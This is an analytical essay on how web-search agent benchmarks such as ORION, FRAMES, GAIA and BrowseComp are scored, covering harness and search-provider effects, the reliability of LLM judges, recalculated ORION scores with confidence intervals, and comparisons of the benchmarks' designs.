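*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) introduced software for testing many agents under common conditions. The project's website includes results for several models on the same 165 GAIA questions in two harnesses: HAL Generalist Agent, which handles many kinds of task, and HF Open Deep Research, which specializes in web research. The table below combines results from the leaderboard's pages *GAIA Benchmark*, *HF Open Deep Research* and *DeepSeek R1*.

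| Model | HAL Generalist Agent | HF Open Deep Research |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, high reasoning effort | 64.2% | 35.8% |
| o4-mini, low reasoning effort | 58.2% | 47.9% |
| o4-mini, high reasoning effort | 54.5% | 55.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 36.4% | 28.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 30.3% | 24.8% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered 47 more questions correctly in one harness than in the other, a difference far too large to be due to chance. The harness also changed the ranking, with Claude scoring higher than both versions of o4-mini in HAL Generalist Agent and lower than both in HF Open Deep Research.

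The generalist harness wasn't always better. On the leaderboard, Claude Opus 4 without high reasoning effort scored 30.3% with it and 57.6% with HF Open Deep Research. Each score comes from a single run, so a gap this large could be due to a fault in one of the runs or to the design of the harness.

Kapoor and colleagues found many such faults when they used a language model to inspect agents' logs on three other benchmarks. In about 40% of failed tasks, the agent met at least one obstacle outside its control, such as a crashing browser or a missing file. Agents on one benchmark also received conflicting instructions. The benchmark's instructions were to return a blank if they couldn't find the answer, while the harness's were to return an answer and mark it as unsuccessful. Some models lost credit because they then returned an explanation of why they had no answer.

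A harness also sets how much a model reasons before it acts. Kapoor and colleagues found that greater reasoning effort left accuracy unchanged or lowered it in 21 of 36 comparisons. A model's name doesn't fully identify the version tested, because some providers replace a model without changing its name.

### Search providers and search budgets

OpenRouter's *BrowseComp* (2026) compares search providers while keeping the model fixed. OpenRouter sells access to models and search services, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. The table below gives Claude Opus 5's accuracy on BrowseComp questions with different providers and search-turn limits.

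| Search provider | 1 turn | 5 turns | 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 35.8% | 66.5% | 89.0% |
| Parallel | 30.8% | 57.8% | 86.3% |
| Exa | 29.4% | 52.5% | 82.2% |

The turn limit affected scores much more than the provider did. With Perplexity, going from one turn to 25 added 53 percentage points, while the largest gap between providers at any turn limit was 14 points. An agent with few turns may not reach an answer. In an example OpenRouter published, an agent with one turn used it for two broad searches for a comic character and stopped before naming anyone.

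The turn limit can also change which model scores higher. With one turn and Perplexity, GPT-5.6 Sol beat Claude Opus 5 by 46.3% to 35.8%, but with 25 turns Claude won by 89.0% to 82.4%. DeepSeek V4 Flash, a much cheaper model, scored 77.0% with 25 turns, more than Claude scored with five. The number of questions varied between runs, and this DeepSeek run had only 100, so small differences mean little.

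In *Similar Accuracy, Unequal Evidence*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) gave the same GPT-5.4 agent 100 questions from SEAL-Hard and changed only the search service. The agent answered 25 correctly with Brave, 25 with Tavily and 26 with Firecrawl. The uncertainty is wide enough that the true gap between Brave and Tavily could be nine questions.

The totals were similar, but the search results differed. Brave's results contained enough evidence to answer 30 of the questions before the agent opened any page, compared with 16 for each of the other providers. The agent also answered different questions correctly with different providers, and it answered 44 correctly with at least one of them. Some of this variation would probably appear even if the agent ran three times with the same provider, so measuring how much comes from the search service would require repeated runs.

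The two comparisons may differ because OpenRouter's agent could read only the excerpts in the search results. Selvam and Ghosh's agent could also open full pages, using the same page reader with every provider. This may have helped it make up for poor excerpts. The comparisons also used different questions, and no provider appeared in both.

Scores are easier to compare when every model uses the same search tool. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) uses Brave for all models in its search test because performance depends heavily on the tool. However, a model that ranks first with Brave might not rank first with another service.

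The harness also has to handle long searches, which can fill the model's context, the text it can consider at once. Zhao and colleagues tested ways of doing this with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. In the best version, the harness discarded all earlier search results when the context was 80% full and started again from the original question. It also checked that a proposed answer met every condition before accepting it. Accuracy rose from 58.8% to 72.9% on BrowseComp and from 10.0% to 16.8% on LoHoSearch. LoHoSearch accuracy thus rose by about two thirds in relative terms, though Zhao and colleagues emphasize how small the gain is in percentage points.

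### Default settings

Huang and colleagues ran the commercial systems through their public interfaces with default settings, to match what a typical user would get. This is a reasonable way to compare products but a weaker test of the models inside them, because a company may choose defaults that keep answers quick and cheap. The ORION scores don't measure how much better the same products would have done with more searches or more reasoning.

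ManuSearch's developers chose its reading method and reader after experiments on FRAMES and GAIA, and they gave it a closed-book fallback. They didn't tune it on ORION in those experiments, but they had configured it for hard questions, while the products it was compared with ran in their everyday settings. A fairer comparison would also match the systems' running time or cost.

Zhao and colleagues also used the default setting when a model offered a choice of reasoning modes. Their results list GPT-5.5 and two Claude models as running without reasoning, while the DeepSeek models ran with it. Other settings can change a score considerably, so these results may not be the best each model could do.

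### DRBENCHER's test without search

The models tested on DRBENCHER almost certainly had no web access in the final evaluation, although its questions are meant for agents that can browse. The best reported score is 20%, from Claude Opus 4.6. Lee and colleagues publish the full prompt and settings, which include no search tool, browser or code interpreter. They ask the model to think step by step, name the entity and give a number. In their error analysis, they also describe models recalling wrong values from memory.

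The difficulty filter let gpt-oss-120b use tools for up to 200 rounds per attempt, so it shows that the questions are hard for one agent with tools. It doesn't show how Claude or any other leading model would score with the same tools.

The 20% is a closed-book score. It measures how often Claude Opus 4.6, unaided, could identify the entity a question described, remember the necessary figures and do the calculation. It is not evidence that web-search agents fail 80% of such questions, since they can look up a company's accounts instead of remembering them.

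Lee and colleagues graded answers with a program instead of an LLM judge. The program read the number after the word "ANSWER" and applied the 2% margin, or required an exact match for history questions. This method gives the same result every time, but it works only when answers have a fixed format.

### ORION's judge

Huang and colleagues instruct ORION's LLM judge to accept an answer only if it "fully aligns" with the meaning and key information of the gold answer. If the gold answer lists several options, matching any one is enough.

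The prompt has no rule for rounded numbers or for answers that give two possibilities. For example, an agent could answer the Heaton question with "86 years, or 97 if you count from independence". One judge might accept this because it contains the gold answer, while another might reject it because it gives two numbers.

The paper also gives conflicting accounts of which model graded the answers. The main text names GPT-4o as the judge for all three benchmarks, but the appendix says that GPT-4o-mini, a smaller and cheaper model, evaluated all the tasks. One of these statements may be left over from an earlier draft, or the team may have used both models. Anyone reproducing the results would have to guess which judge to use, and the choice could change the scores by a few points.

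### How often LLM judges are wrong

LLM judges usually grade correctly when they are given a reliable gold answer. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, tested 60 judges, combining ten models, three prompts and two levels of reasoning effort. Each judge was given the correct answers and graded the same 600 short responses to very difficult questions. Accuracy averaged 96.5% and ranged from 92.7% to 98.3%.

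These figures are probably a little too high. When at least 90% of the judges agreed on an answer, Vaugrante and Hagendorff treated the majority verdict as the truth, and resolved only the other 47 answers by hand. A mistake that nearly every judge made would count as correct. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) reports a lower figure, about 92%, for its judge on short answers.

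Judges with similar accuracy can make opposite mistakes. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's study, wrong answers that the judges had accepted made up 81% of their errors with the shortest prompt and 52% with the longest. ORION's prompt is short, which might make its judge lenient. But *Synthetic Data Generation & Multi-Step RL for Reasoning & Tool Use* (2025) checked 100 maths answers by hand and found that GPT-4o had wrongly rejected 10% and wrongly accepted none. All the errors involved units. Many of ORION's answers are numbers of years, metres or people, so the same problem could arise there.

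A judge may also favour models from its own company. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's study, nearly all of Gemini 3.7 Flash's grading errors were wrong answers it had accepted, and another Gemini model had written all the answers. They suggest favouritism as a possible cause, but the judge may be lenient towards all models. Favouritism could also affect ORION's results, because an OpenAI model marked the answers of OpenAI's own search product.

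*When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026) compared judges with people who looked up the facts themselves, using answers to two older sets of general-knowledge questions. A judge that saw only the list of accepted answers wrongly accepted about 3% of incorrect answers and rejected about 20% of correct ones. Requiring an exact match with the list rejected 82% of correct answers.

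This judge looks much less reliable than Vaugrante and Hagendorff's largely because the gold answers differ. In earlier tests, Feng and colleagues found that when judges rejected correct answers, it was mostly because the list of accepted answers was incomplete. A better judge can't fix this unless it has another source of facts. ORION's accepted variants therefore matter as much as its choice of judge.

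The effect on a score depends on how many answers are really correct. If c is the true share of correct answers, m is the share of correct answers the judge rejects and w is the share of wrong answers it accepts, the reported score is

c(1 − m) + (1 − c)w

The table below applies this to a strict judge and a lenient one. The strict judge has the error rates Feng and colleagues measured (m = 19.8%, w = 2.7%). The lenient judge rejects 1% of correct answers and accepts 4% of wrong ones, the rates *Synthetic Data Generation & Multi-Step RL for Reasoning & Tool Use* reports for another model on 100 HotpotQA answers.

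| True accuracy | Score from the strict judge | Score from the lenient judge |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 14% |
| 35% | 30% | 37% |
| 90% | 72% | 90% |

An agent that really answers 35% of questions correctly could score 30% or 37%, depending on the judge and the list of accepted answers. Grading errors of this size could move a product across ORION's 30% line, but they couldn't turn a good score into a very low one.

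For LoHoSearch, Zhao and colleagues graded every answer twice and averaged the scores, because they found that a single judge and prompt could be too strict or too lenient. They gave GPT-4.1 the grading prompt from BrowseComp and Qwen2.5-32B the one from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Vaugrante and Hagendorff also recommend combining two or three models. Averaging helps when the judges make opposite errors, but not when both accept the same wrong answer. Such errors matter most on hard tests like LoHoSearch, where most models scored below 16%. If both judges accepted 4% of wrong answers, a model with a true accuracy of 10% would score 13.6%.

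## What ORION's scores show when read closely

The claim that leading search products score under 30% on ORION rests most directly on a test of three Chinese products. Huang and colleagues report that Kimi Exploration Edition answered 17.1% of the questions correctly, Qwen2.5-Max Search 20.3% and Doubao Search 26.8%.

A larger table in the same paper adds four more commercial entries, two versions of ManuSearch and four language models without web access. One of these language models, DeepSeek-R1, scored 36.6% from memory alone, higher than every commercial search product that Huang and colleagues tested on ORION. Only ManuSearch did better. A product's score on ORION must therefore depend on much more than how well it searches.

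### The scores, recalculated

The paper calculates the overall score differently in its two tables. The smaller table counts all 310 questions equally, while the larger one averages the English and Chinese percentages, although ORION has 140 English questions and 170 Chinese ones. GPT-4o Search Preview, for example, scored 38.6% in English and 22.9% in Chinese, for a reported overall score of 30.8%. The English and Chinese scores correspond to 54 and 39 correct answers, or 93 out of 310, which is 30%.

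The table below shows how many questions each system answered correctly, calculated from the published percentages, and a recalculated overall score that weights every question equally.

| System | Type | English (of 140) | Chinese (of 170) | Total (of 310) | Recalculated | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ManuSearch (R1 and V3) | Open-source agent | 67 | 63 | 130 | 41.9% | 42.5% |
| ManuSearch (QwQ) | Open-source agent | 56 | 59 | 115 | 37.1% | 37.4% |
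| DeepSeek-R1 | Closed-book | 53 | 60 | 113 | 36.5% | 36.6% |
| GPT-4o Search Preview | Commercial search | 54 | 39 | 93 | 30.0% | 30.8% |
| Doubao Search | Commercial search | 43 | 40 | 83 | 26.8% | 26.8% |
| QwQ-32B | Closed-book | 38 | 40 | 78 | 25.2% | 25.3% |
| GPT-4o | Closed-book | 38 | 34 | 72 | 23.2% | 23.6% |
| Perplexity Sonar Reasoning Pro | Commercial search | 37 | 33 | 70 | 22.6% | 22.9% |
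| Qwen2.5-Max Search | Commercial search | 29 | 34 | 63 | 20.3% | 20.3% |
| Kimi Exploration Edition | Commercial search | 28 | 25 | 53 | 17.1% | 17.1% |
| Kimi Search | Commercial search | 20 | 19 | 39 | 12.6% | 12.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Closed-book | 20 | 19 | 39 | 12.6% | 12.8% |
| Exa Search Pro | Commercial search | 12 | 20 | 32 | 10.3% | 10.7% |

The recalculation changes no score by more than a point and leaves the ranking the same. It lowers GPT-4o Search Preview's score from just above 30% to 30%.

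Some of the published figures look odd. Exa's 10.7% doesn't match either way of averaging. Kimi Search has the same scores as Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct in both languages, although the two differ on the paper's other two benchmarks. The match may be a coincidence, or someone may have copied one row's figures into the other. Kimi also appears twice with different scores, as "Kimi Search" and as the "Exploration Edition", and the paper doesn't explain how the two differ.

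### How precise the scores are

With only 310 questions, a system's score depends partly on which questions the test makers happened to include. The usual 95% interval for a share p of n questions is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Doubao answered 26.8% of 310 questions correctly, which gives a margin of error of 4.9 percentage points and a 95% confidence interval of about 22% to 32%. The interval for GPT-4o Search Preview is 25% to 35%. Doubao's true accuracy on questions of this kind could therefore be above 30%, and GPT-4o Search Preview's could be below it. These intervals don't account for wrong gold answers or grading errors, which would add to the uncertainty.

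The best version of ManuSearch answered 17 more questions correctly than DeepSeek-R1 did from memory, a difference of 5.5 percentage points. If the two results came from separate sets of questions, the 95% interval for that difference would run from about −2 to 13 points. That range includes zero, so the totals don't clearly show that ManuSearch did better.

Both systems answered the same questions, however, so a paired test, which uses only the questions that exactly one system got right, would be more informative. Suppose ManuSearch alone solved 25 questions and DeepSeek-R1 alone solved 8, a gap of 17. If the two systems were equally good, chance would produce a split at least that uneven only about 0.5% of the time. If the split were 70 to 53, also a gap of 17, the figure would be about 15%. The paper gives only totals, so readers can't tell which case is closer to the truth.

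DeepSeek-R1's lead over most of the products is more certain. It answered 30 more questions than Doubao, and the interval for that difference, about 2 to 17 points, excludes zero even without a paired test. Its 20-question lead over GPT-4o Search Preview is less certain, with an interval from about −1 to 14 points.

### What DeepSeek-R1 knew and how it reasoned

DeepSeek-R1 couldn't look anything up, so apart from lucky guesses, its 113 correct answers relied on facts it had learned in training. A model from early 2025 could therefore answer more than a third of ORION's questions without search. This fits the earlier evidence that many of ORION's subjects are less famous but not obscure.

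Closed-book scores vary widely between benchmarks. In *DeepStress* (2026), GPT-5 mini at its highest reasoning setting answered 69% of HotpotQA questions without search, but only 2% of BrowseComp-Plus questions. DeepSeek-R1's score on ORION is between the two, but it is a different model, and *LiveBrowseComp* found that some newer models answer far more of BrowseComp from memory.

Memory alone doesn't explain why DeepSeek-R1 did so much better than GPT-4o on ORION when neither could search. DeepSeek's paper on the model, *DeepSeek R1*, reports that GPT-4o scored 38.2% on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 30.1%. GPT-4o led even though OpenAI collected those questions adversarially against GPT-4's answers, as Pham and colleagues note. On a Chinese counterpart, DeepSeek-R1 led by 63.7% to 58.7%. If ORION mainly tested memory for single facts, GPT-4o should have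 done better on the English questions, but it answered 38 of them and DeepSeek-R1 answered 53.

The likelier reason is that DeepSeek-R1 reasons at length before answering and GPT-4o does not. Two of the smaller models provide a cleaner comparison. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, was built on Qwen2.5-32B and has the same number of parameters (Alibaba, 2025), so it probably shares most of its stored facts with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. QwQ answered 78 ORION questions from memory, and Qwen2.5 answered 39. The comparison is weaker because the Qwen2.5 figure is one of the two that match Kimi Search's.

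Reasoning can help a model do the arithmetic and combine clues, but it can also help it recall facts, as Calderon and colleagues found with Gemini 3 Pro. ORION's totals can't separate these effects. DeepSeek-V3, the model from which DeepSeek developed R1, would have made a useful comparison, but the paper has no closed-book score for it.

### The models and filter behind the product scores

Some products may have scored below DeepSeek-R1 because they used weaker models. GPT-4o Search Preview appears from its name to be a version of GPT-4o, which scored 23.2% closed-book. The search product answered 21 more questions correctly than GPT-4o did closed-book, so search probably helped. But without search, GPT-4o was 41 questions behind DeepSeek-R1.

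Perplexity's result is harder to explain this way. According to OpenRouter's *Perplexity* listing, Sonar Reasoning Pro runs on DeepSeek R1. It answered 70 questions correctly with web access, fewer than the 113 that DeepSeek-R1 answered without it. Perplexity may have altered the model or limited how long it reasons, and the default settings may have allowed too little searching. Still, a product built on a model should normally do at least as well as the model alone. Huang and colleagues don't identify the models underlying the other products.

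ORION's difficulty filter relied on assistants such as ChatGPT, which could also have lowered the scores of OpenAI's models. The paper doesn't name DeepSeek-R1 among those assistants. Something similar may have happened on SEAL-Hard, where Pham and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 scored 22.4% without search, while GPT-4.1 scored 20.5% and GPT-4o scored 15.0% with search. Both GPT models had been used to filter questions for SEAL-0, the hardest part of SEAL-Hard, and both scored zero on it. DeepSeek-R1 answered 6 of SEAL-0's 111 questions correctly without search.

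A filter aimed at ChatGPT would affect other companies' products less. It might still lower their scores if they tend to fail the same questions, but it is a weak explanation for Perplexity's score, since that product apparently used DeepSeek-R1 too.

### When search results make answers worse

A search can also lower accuracy by giving a model bad information. When Pham and colleagues tested this on SEAL-Hard by inserting Google results into DeepSeek-R1's prompt, the model's accuracy fell from 22.4% to 11.0%. The loss was greatest on older and more stable facts. Accuracy fell from 32.9% to 15.2% on questions whose answers never change, but rose slightly, from 6.2% to 7.8%, on fast-changing ones. Many of ORION's questions also concern fixed facts, such as birth years, that a model may already know.

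The harm a bad page does depends heavily on the page. *DRNOISE* (2026) added one deliberately misleading document to the documents an agent could find. Accuracy fell by 66 to 88 percentage points for the four models that had done well without it. GPT-5.4 dropped from 81.7% to 15.7%, even though it had retrieved the true value in all 100 cases checked. It also stopped sooner, after an average of 4.5 searches instead of 7.1.

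Ordinary web pages seem to lower accuracy much less. *MERRIN* (2026), a benchmark whose evidence includes images and video, tested an agent that received the right sources mixed with live search results. Removing the live results raised accuracy by only 2.1 points.

ORION's questions are closer to ordinary searches than to a planted falsehood, and unlike SealQA's, they weren't written to attract misleading results. Two results also count against distraction as a general explanation: GPT-4o Search Preview did better than GPT-4o, and ManuSearch with DeepSeek-R1 as its planner did at least as well as DeepSeek-R1 alone. ManuSearch reads whole pages and extracts the relevant passages before passing them to the planner, which may protect the planner from some of the noise. Distraction could well have contributed to Perplexity's low score, but confirming this would require the product's search records.

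GPT-4o Search Preview probably trails DeepSeek-R1 mainly because its model is weaker, and partly because of the filter. For Perplexity, the more likely reasons are its settings and how it handles search results.

### English and Chinese

Twelve of the thirteen entries, all except Exa, scored higher in English than in Chinese, including all four search products from Chinese companies. The gap was widest for GPT-4o Search Preview, which scored 38.6% in English and 22.9% in Chinese, and narrowest for Qwen2.5-Max Search, at 20.7% and 20.0%.

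The comparison between closed-book models and products also differs by language. DeepSeek-R1, a closed-book model, beat every product on the Chinese questions but not on the English ones, where it answered 53 and GPT-4o Search Preview answered 54. Its overall lead over GPT-4o Search Preview comes entirely from the Chinese questions, where it won by 60 to 39.

The next table shows how many more questions each model answered with search than without it. These differences only approximate the gains from search, because GPT-4o Search Preview may differ from GPT-4o in other ways and ManuSearch uses additional models to search or read.

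| Model and search system | English | Chinese | Overall gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → GPT-4o Search Preview | +16 | +5 | 6.8 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 → ManuSearch (R1 and V3) | +14 | +3 | 5.5 points |
| QwQ-32B → ManuSearch (QwQ) | +18 | +19 | 11.9 points |

GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 made most of their gains in English, possibly because the search tools covered Chinese websites less well. ManuSearch uses Google for both languages and prefers Wikipedia when sources conflict, which may suit English questions better. But QwQ gained just as much in Chinese with the same search tool, so Google must have found useful pages for many of the Chinese questions.

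DeepSeek-R1 may have gained little from search in Chinese because it already knew many of the facts that Google could find. Closed-book DeepSeek-R1 and the two versions of ManuSearch each answered about 60 of the 170 Chinese questions correctly. If they answered largely the same 60, the others may depend on pages that Google doesn't list, or may have faulty gold answers. If they answered different questions, the similar totals mean little. Only results for individual questions could show which is the case.

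The Chinese questions may be harder, so lower scores on them don't show that search agents are generally worse in Chinese. The two sets differ in size, and Huang and colleagues don't report matching them for subject or difficulty.

### Accuracy by number of operations

Huang and colleagues also break down the scores of five systems by the number of reasoning operations a question requires. They conclude that every model's performance "consistently declines" as the number of operations increases. The table below gives their figures and the approximate number of questions in each group, calculated from the published percentages.

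| Operations | Questions | Kimi Exploration | Doubao | Qwen2.5-Max | ManuSearch (QwQ) | ManuSearch (R1 and V3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 24.3% | 36.3% | 25.2% | 34.4% | 36.5% |
| 2 | 140 | 17.8% | 28.5% | 20.4% | 41.5% | 45.3% |
| 3 | 117 | 15.5% | 23.7% | 21.3% | 38.2% | 46.2% |
| 4 | 17 | 13.1% | 20.5% | 17.5% | 25.8% | 31.9% |

Only Kimi's and Doubao's scores fall with each increase in the number of operations. Qwen2.5-Max's score falls overall but rises slightly between two and three operations. Both versions of ManuSearch score higher on questions with two or three operations than on those with one, and the R1 version scores highest on those with three. Both versions fall below their one-operation scores only in the group with the most operations.

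That group has only 17 questions. The R1 version of ManuSearch scored 31.9% on them, with a 95% interval of roughly 10% to 54%, so the drop could easily be due to chance. Even Doubao's fall from 36.3% on questions with one operation to 23.7% on those with three isn't statistically clear, because there are only 36 one-operation questions.

The difficulty filter also complicates the comparison, because annotators could often add an operation to an easy draft. A question that stayed in the benchmark with only one operation was therefore probably difficult for some other reason. The one-operation questions may involve rarer facts than the rest, which would hide some of the effect of adding operations.

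Doubao and the R1 version of ManuSearch scored almost the same on one-operation questions, but ManuSearch scored nearly twice as high on three-operation questions, a gap too large to be due to chance. ManuSearch may have done better because it asks one small question at a time, or because of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. The breakdown leaves out closed-book DeepSeek-R1, whose scores would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

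These figures also don't quite match the main results. Weighted by group size, the R1 version's scores average 43.9%, compared with its overall score of 41.9%, and the other four systems' averages are also slightly above their overall scores. A single run on 17 questions can't produce a score of 31.9%, since five correct answers would be 29.4% and six would be 35.3%. Huang and colleagues may have averaged several runs for this table, but the paper doesn't say so.

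### Systems without an ORION score

OpenAI Deep Research has no ORION score. Huang and colleagues include it in their larger table with a GAIA result from another study. That result was far higher than any other listed system's, so the "under 30%" claim does not cover what was probably the strongest web-search agent at the time.

The first version of the paper, which Huang and colleagues posted in May 2025, omits Deep Research and states that ManuSearch outperforms all the closed-source search systems on the three benchmarks. The published version keeps that sentence, although the added GAIA result contradicts it. The ORION scores are the same in both versions, so they date from May 2025 or earlier.

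No later ORION scores appear to have been published, and the dataset card, *ORION Evaluation Results*, still lists only the original three products. It is therefore unknown how well any current model would do, with or without search. The questions and answers are also now online, so in a new test a model may have seen them in training, and an agent could find them with a search.

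## FRAMES and GAIA compared with ORION

Huang and colleagues also tested many of their systems on FRAMES and GAIA, two older benchmarks whose makers didn't look for obscure subjects. If a system does badly on all three, ORION's rare entities are unlikely to be the main reason. The results also show how much search helped the same models on each test.

### How people wrote FRAMES

Krishna and colleagues first tried to get a language model to write the FRAMES questions. They gave Gemini 1.5 Pro several Wikipedia extracts at a time and asked for questions that needed all of them. In more than 30% of cases the model made up the question or answer, and it struggled to write questions that needed more than four articles. Even the sample question in the prompt wrongly puts the dodo, a relative of pigeons, in the heron family. After the researchers cleaned up the questions by hand, the model that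 wrote them could answer only about 32%.

The instructions therefore seemed to produce hard questions, but the model made too many errors to be used for writing them. Krishna and colleagues gave similar instructions to experienced human annotators, who wrote 824 questions and listed the Wikipedia articles needed to answer each one. About 71% of the questions need two or three articles.

The annotators labelled each question with one or more of five reasoning types. The most common, at about 36%, is multiple constraints, where several clues together lead to one answer. Numerical reasoning accounts for about 20%. The others are reading tables, working through timelines, and what the paper calls post-processing, such as converting a year into Roman numerals.

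Three months after collecting the data for FRAMES, annotators rechecked the answers against the listed articles and removed the 5.5% of questions whose answers were no longer true. They added dates to questions whose answers could change, and dropped yes-or-no questions because a model could guess right about half the time. Like the ORION paper, the FRAMES paper describes people confirming a recorded answer rather than solving the question without seeing it, so they could have missed a second valid answer. The FRAMES paper doesn't report a human score.

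### A FRAMES question, step by step

One FRAMES question is how old the 1975 winner of the Lenore Marshall Poetry Prize would have been on the day Rupi Kaur released her book *Milk and Honey*. The agent has to find the winner, Cid Corman, and then two dates. Corman was born on June 21, 1924, and the book came out on November 4, 2014, so the answer is 90.

*Open Deep Search* (Alzubi, Brooks and colleagues, 2025) uses this question to compare its open-source agent with a Perplexity search product. The agent identified Corman, found his birth year and subtracted 1924 from 2014. This gives the right age only because his birthday falls before November. The Perplexity product never identified the winner. It subtracted 1975 from 2014 to get 39, then added 40, a guess at the winner's age in 1975, to get 79.

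The arithmetic is trivial, and the question names the prize and the book. The agent mainly has to work out that it needs a person's name before it can look up a birth date. Corman is not widely known, so FRAMES contains some fairly obscure people even though nobody selected them for obscurity.

### FRAMES with and without the right articles

Krishna and colleagues tested Gemini 1.5 Pro in several conditions:

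| Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Closed-book | 40.8% |
| Four articles retrieved with BM25 | 47.4% |
| Five rounds of search, best version | 66% |
| All the articles the annotators listed | 72.9% |

A single search helped little because it rarely found the right pages. With four articles per question, the model received only about 15% of those it needed.

In the multi-step version, the model wrote five queries in each of five rounds. At first this raised accuracy only to about 52%, partly because the model repeated similar queries. Krishna and colleagues then gave it examples of good search sequences and told it to think step by step and avoid repeating itself. The best version reached 66%, but it also retrieved ten articles per query instead of two, so better planning may not explain the whole improvement.

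On FRAMES, supplying the right articles raised accuracy by 32 points, while the best multi-step search raised it by 25. The result with the articles supplied helps in interpreting other FRAMES scores because it shows roughly how well a model could do with perfect retrieval. Huang and colleagues recorded the evidence pages for ORION but didn't run an equivalent test.

### GAIA's levels and validation

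GAIA covers a wider range of tasks. Besides web research, its questions can involve attached files, including sound recordings, or self-contained puzzles, such as working out which piece is missing from a Rubik's cube. Mialon and colleagues wrote the first questions and gave them as examples to paid annotators, who wrote more. Answers were not supposed to appear in plain text anywhere on the internet, so an agent would have to combine or transform what it found.

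GAIA's questions fall into three levels, according to how many steps and tools the annotators used. Level 1 questions usually take no more than five steps and at most one tool. Level 2 questions take roughly five to ten steps and several tools, and Level 3 has no limit on either. The boundaries are loose, and the earlier question about the *H. pylori* trial is in Level 1 although its writer took eight steps.

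Two new annotators then answered every question independently. A question counted as valid if both reached the original answer, or if one did and the other had made a mistake. Of 623 draft questions, 68% passed without changes, but only 47% of Level 3 questions did. Mialon and colleagues repaired or removed the rest. Writing and checking one question took about two hours of annotator time.

The same annotators supplied the human score of 92%. This score is slightly inflated because it covers only valid questions, and a question was valid only if at least one of the two annotators got it right. The score therefore couldn't have fallen below 50%. Still, 92% means that both annotators were right on about 84% of the valid questions.

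| Level | Questions | Human accuracy | Average human time | GPT-4 with plugins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 146 | 93.9% | 6.8 minutes | 30.3% |
| 2 | 245 | 91.8% | 10.5 minutes | 9.7% |
| 3 | 75 | 87.3% | 17.7 minutes | 0% |

GPT-4 with plugins, which gave it tools such as a web browser, scored about 15% overall. This score was generous because the researchers chose suitable plugins for each question by hand. AutoGPT, a GPT-4 agent that chose its own tools, solved 14.4% of Level 1 questions and only 0.4% of Level 2. Typing the question into a search engine and reading the first page of results answered 7.4% of Level 1 questions and none at the higher levels.

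### A Level 3 GAIA question, step by step

One Level 3 question in GAIA starts from NASA's Astronomy Picture of the Day for January 21, 2006, which shows two astronauts, one of whom appears much smaller than the other. The agent must identify the smaller one's astronaut group, name the member of that group who spent the least time in space, and give that time in minutes. Mialon and colleagues print the answer, "White; 5876", without the steps that lead to it, but readers can reconstruct them from public sources.

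The picture, from the Apollo 12 mission, shows Alan Bean on the Moon with the photographer, Pete Conrad, reflected in his visor. Conrad, the smaller astronaut, belonged to NASA's second group, nine men chosen in 1962, so the agent has to compare their times in space. The question excludes Elliot See, who died before he could fly. Of the others, Ed White spent the least time in space. His only flight lasted 4 days, 1 hour and 56 minutes, or 5,876 minutes.

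None of these people is obscure, and NASA documents their careers thoroughly. The question is hard because the agent must interpret the picture and check everyone in the group. The question also tells the agent to use commas as thousands separators, but the printed answer has none. An agent that follows this instruction will be marked correct only if the marking program ignores the comma.

### The three designs side by side

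| | FRAMES | GAIA | ORION |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question writers | Human annotators | Researchers and human annotators | A language model, then human annotators |
| Choice of entities | Any subject on Wikipedia | No popularity rule | Page views below the domain's median |
| Source of truth | Wikipedia | Web pages, attached files or the question itself | Several web pages, mostly authoritative |
| Skills besides search | Arithmetic, timelines, tables, reformatting | Arithmetic, coding, reading files, images and audio | Arithmetic, timelines, counting, imaginary cases |
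| Validation | Annotators confirm the answer | Two people answer independently | Annotators label the evidence |
| Human score | None published | 92% | None published |
| Answers | Public | 300 hidden, the rest public | Public |
| Language | English | English | English and Chinese |

GAIA's validation makes a low score much easier to interpret. Since people can answer nearly all the questions, an agent that scores 15% is failing at tasks that are possible and have clear answers. FRAMES offers similar evidence, because a 2024 model matched the gold answer on 73% of questions when it was given the articles.

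ORION has neither kind of evidence. The best system in the paper matched the gold answer on about 42% of ORION's questions, so at least that many are probably answerable. The rest may be sound but difficult, or some of them may be faulty.

GAIA's hidden answers also protect it better against contamination, but only if researchers use the questions whose answers are hidden. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) explains that the answers to the validation questions are public and the leaderboard's operators keep the rest private. Most research papers, including Huang and colleagues', use the public set.

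### Gain from search

The next table compares each model's closed-book score with that of a search system that uses the same model or a closely related one. Asterisks mark figures that Huang and colleagues took from other studies.

| Model and search system | FRAMES | GAIA | ORION |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 → ManuSearch | 30.1%* → 71.8% (+41.7) | 31.1%* → 47.6% (+16.5) | 36.6% → 42.5% (+5.9) |
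| QwQ-32B → ManuSearch | 32.5% → 68.4% (+35.9) | 22.3%* → 46.6% (+24.3) | 25.3% → 37.4% (+12.1) |
| GPT-4o → GPT-4o Search Preview | 50.5%* → 65.6%* (+15.1) | 17.5% → 27.1% (+9.6) | 23.6% → 30.8% (+7.2) |

The ORION column uses the published averages, so its gains are slightly larger than those calculated earlier from question counts. All three models gained most on FRAMES and least on ORION.

Differences in room to improve don't explain why search helped QwQ more on GAIA than on ORION. Its closed-book scores on the two were similar, so it had about the same room on both. With search, it gained 53% of the points available above its closed-book score on FRAMES (35.9 out of 67.5), 31% on GAIA and 16% on ORION.

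QwQ gained more on FRAMES than on ORION, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The difference between its gains on GAIA and ORION is less certain, because the GAIA figures come from only 103 questions.

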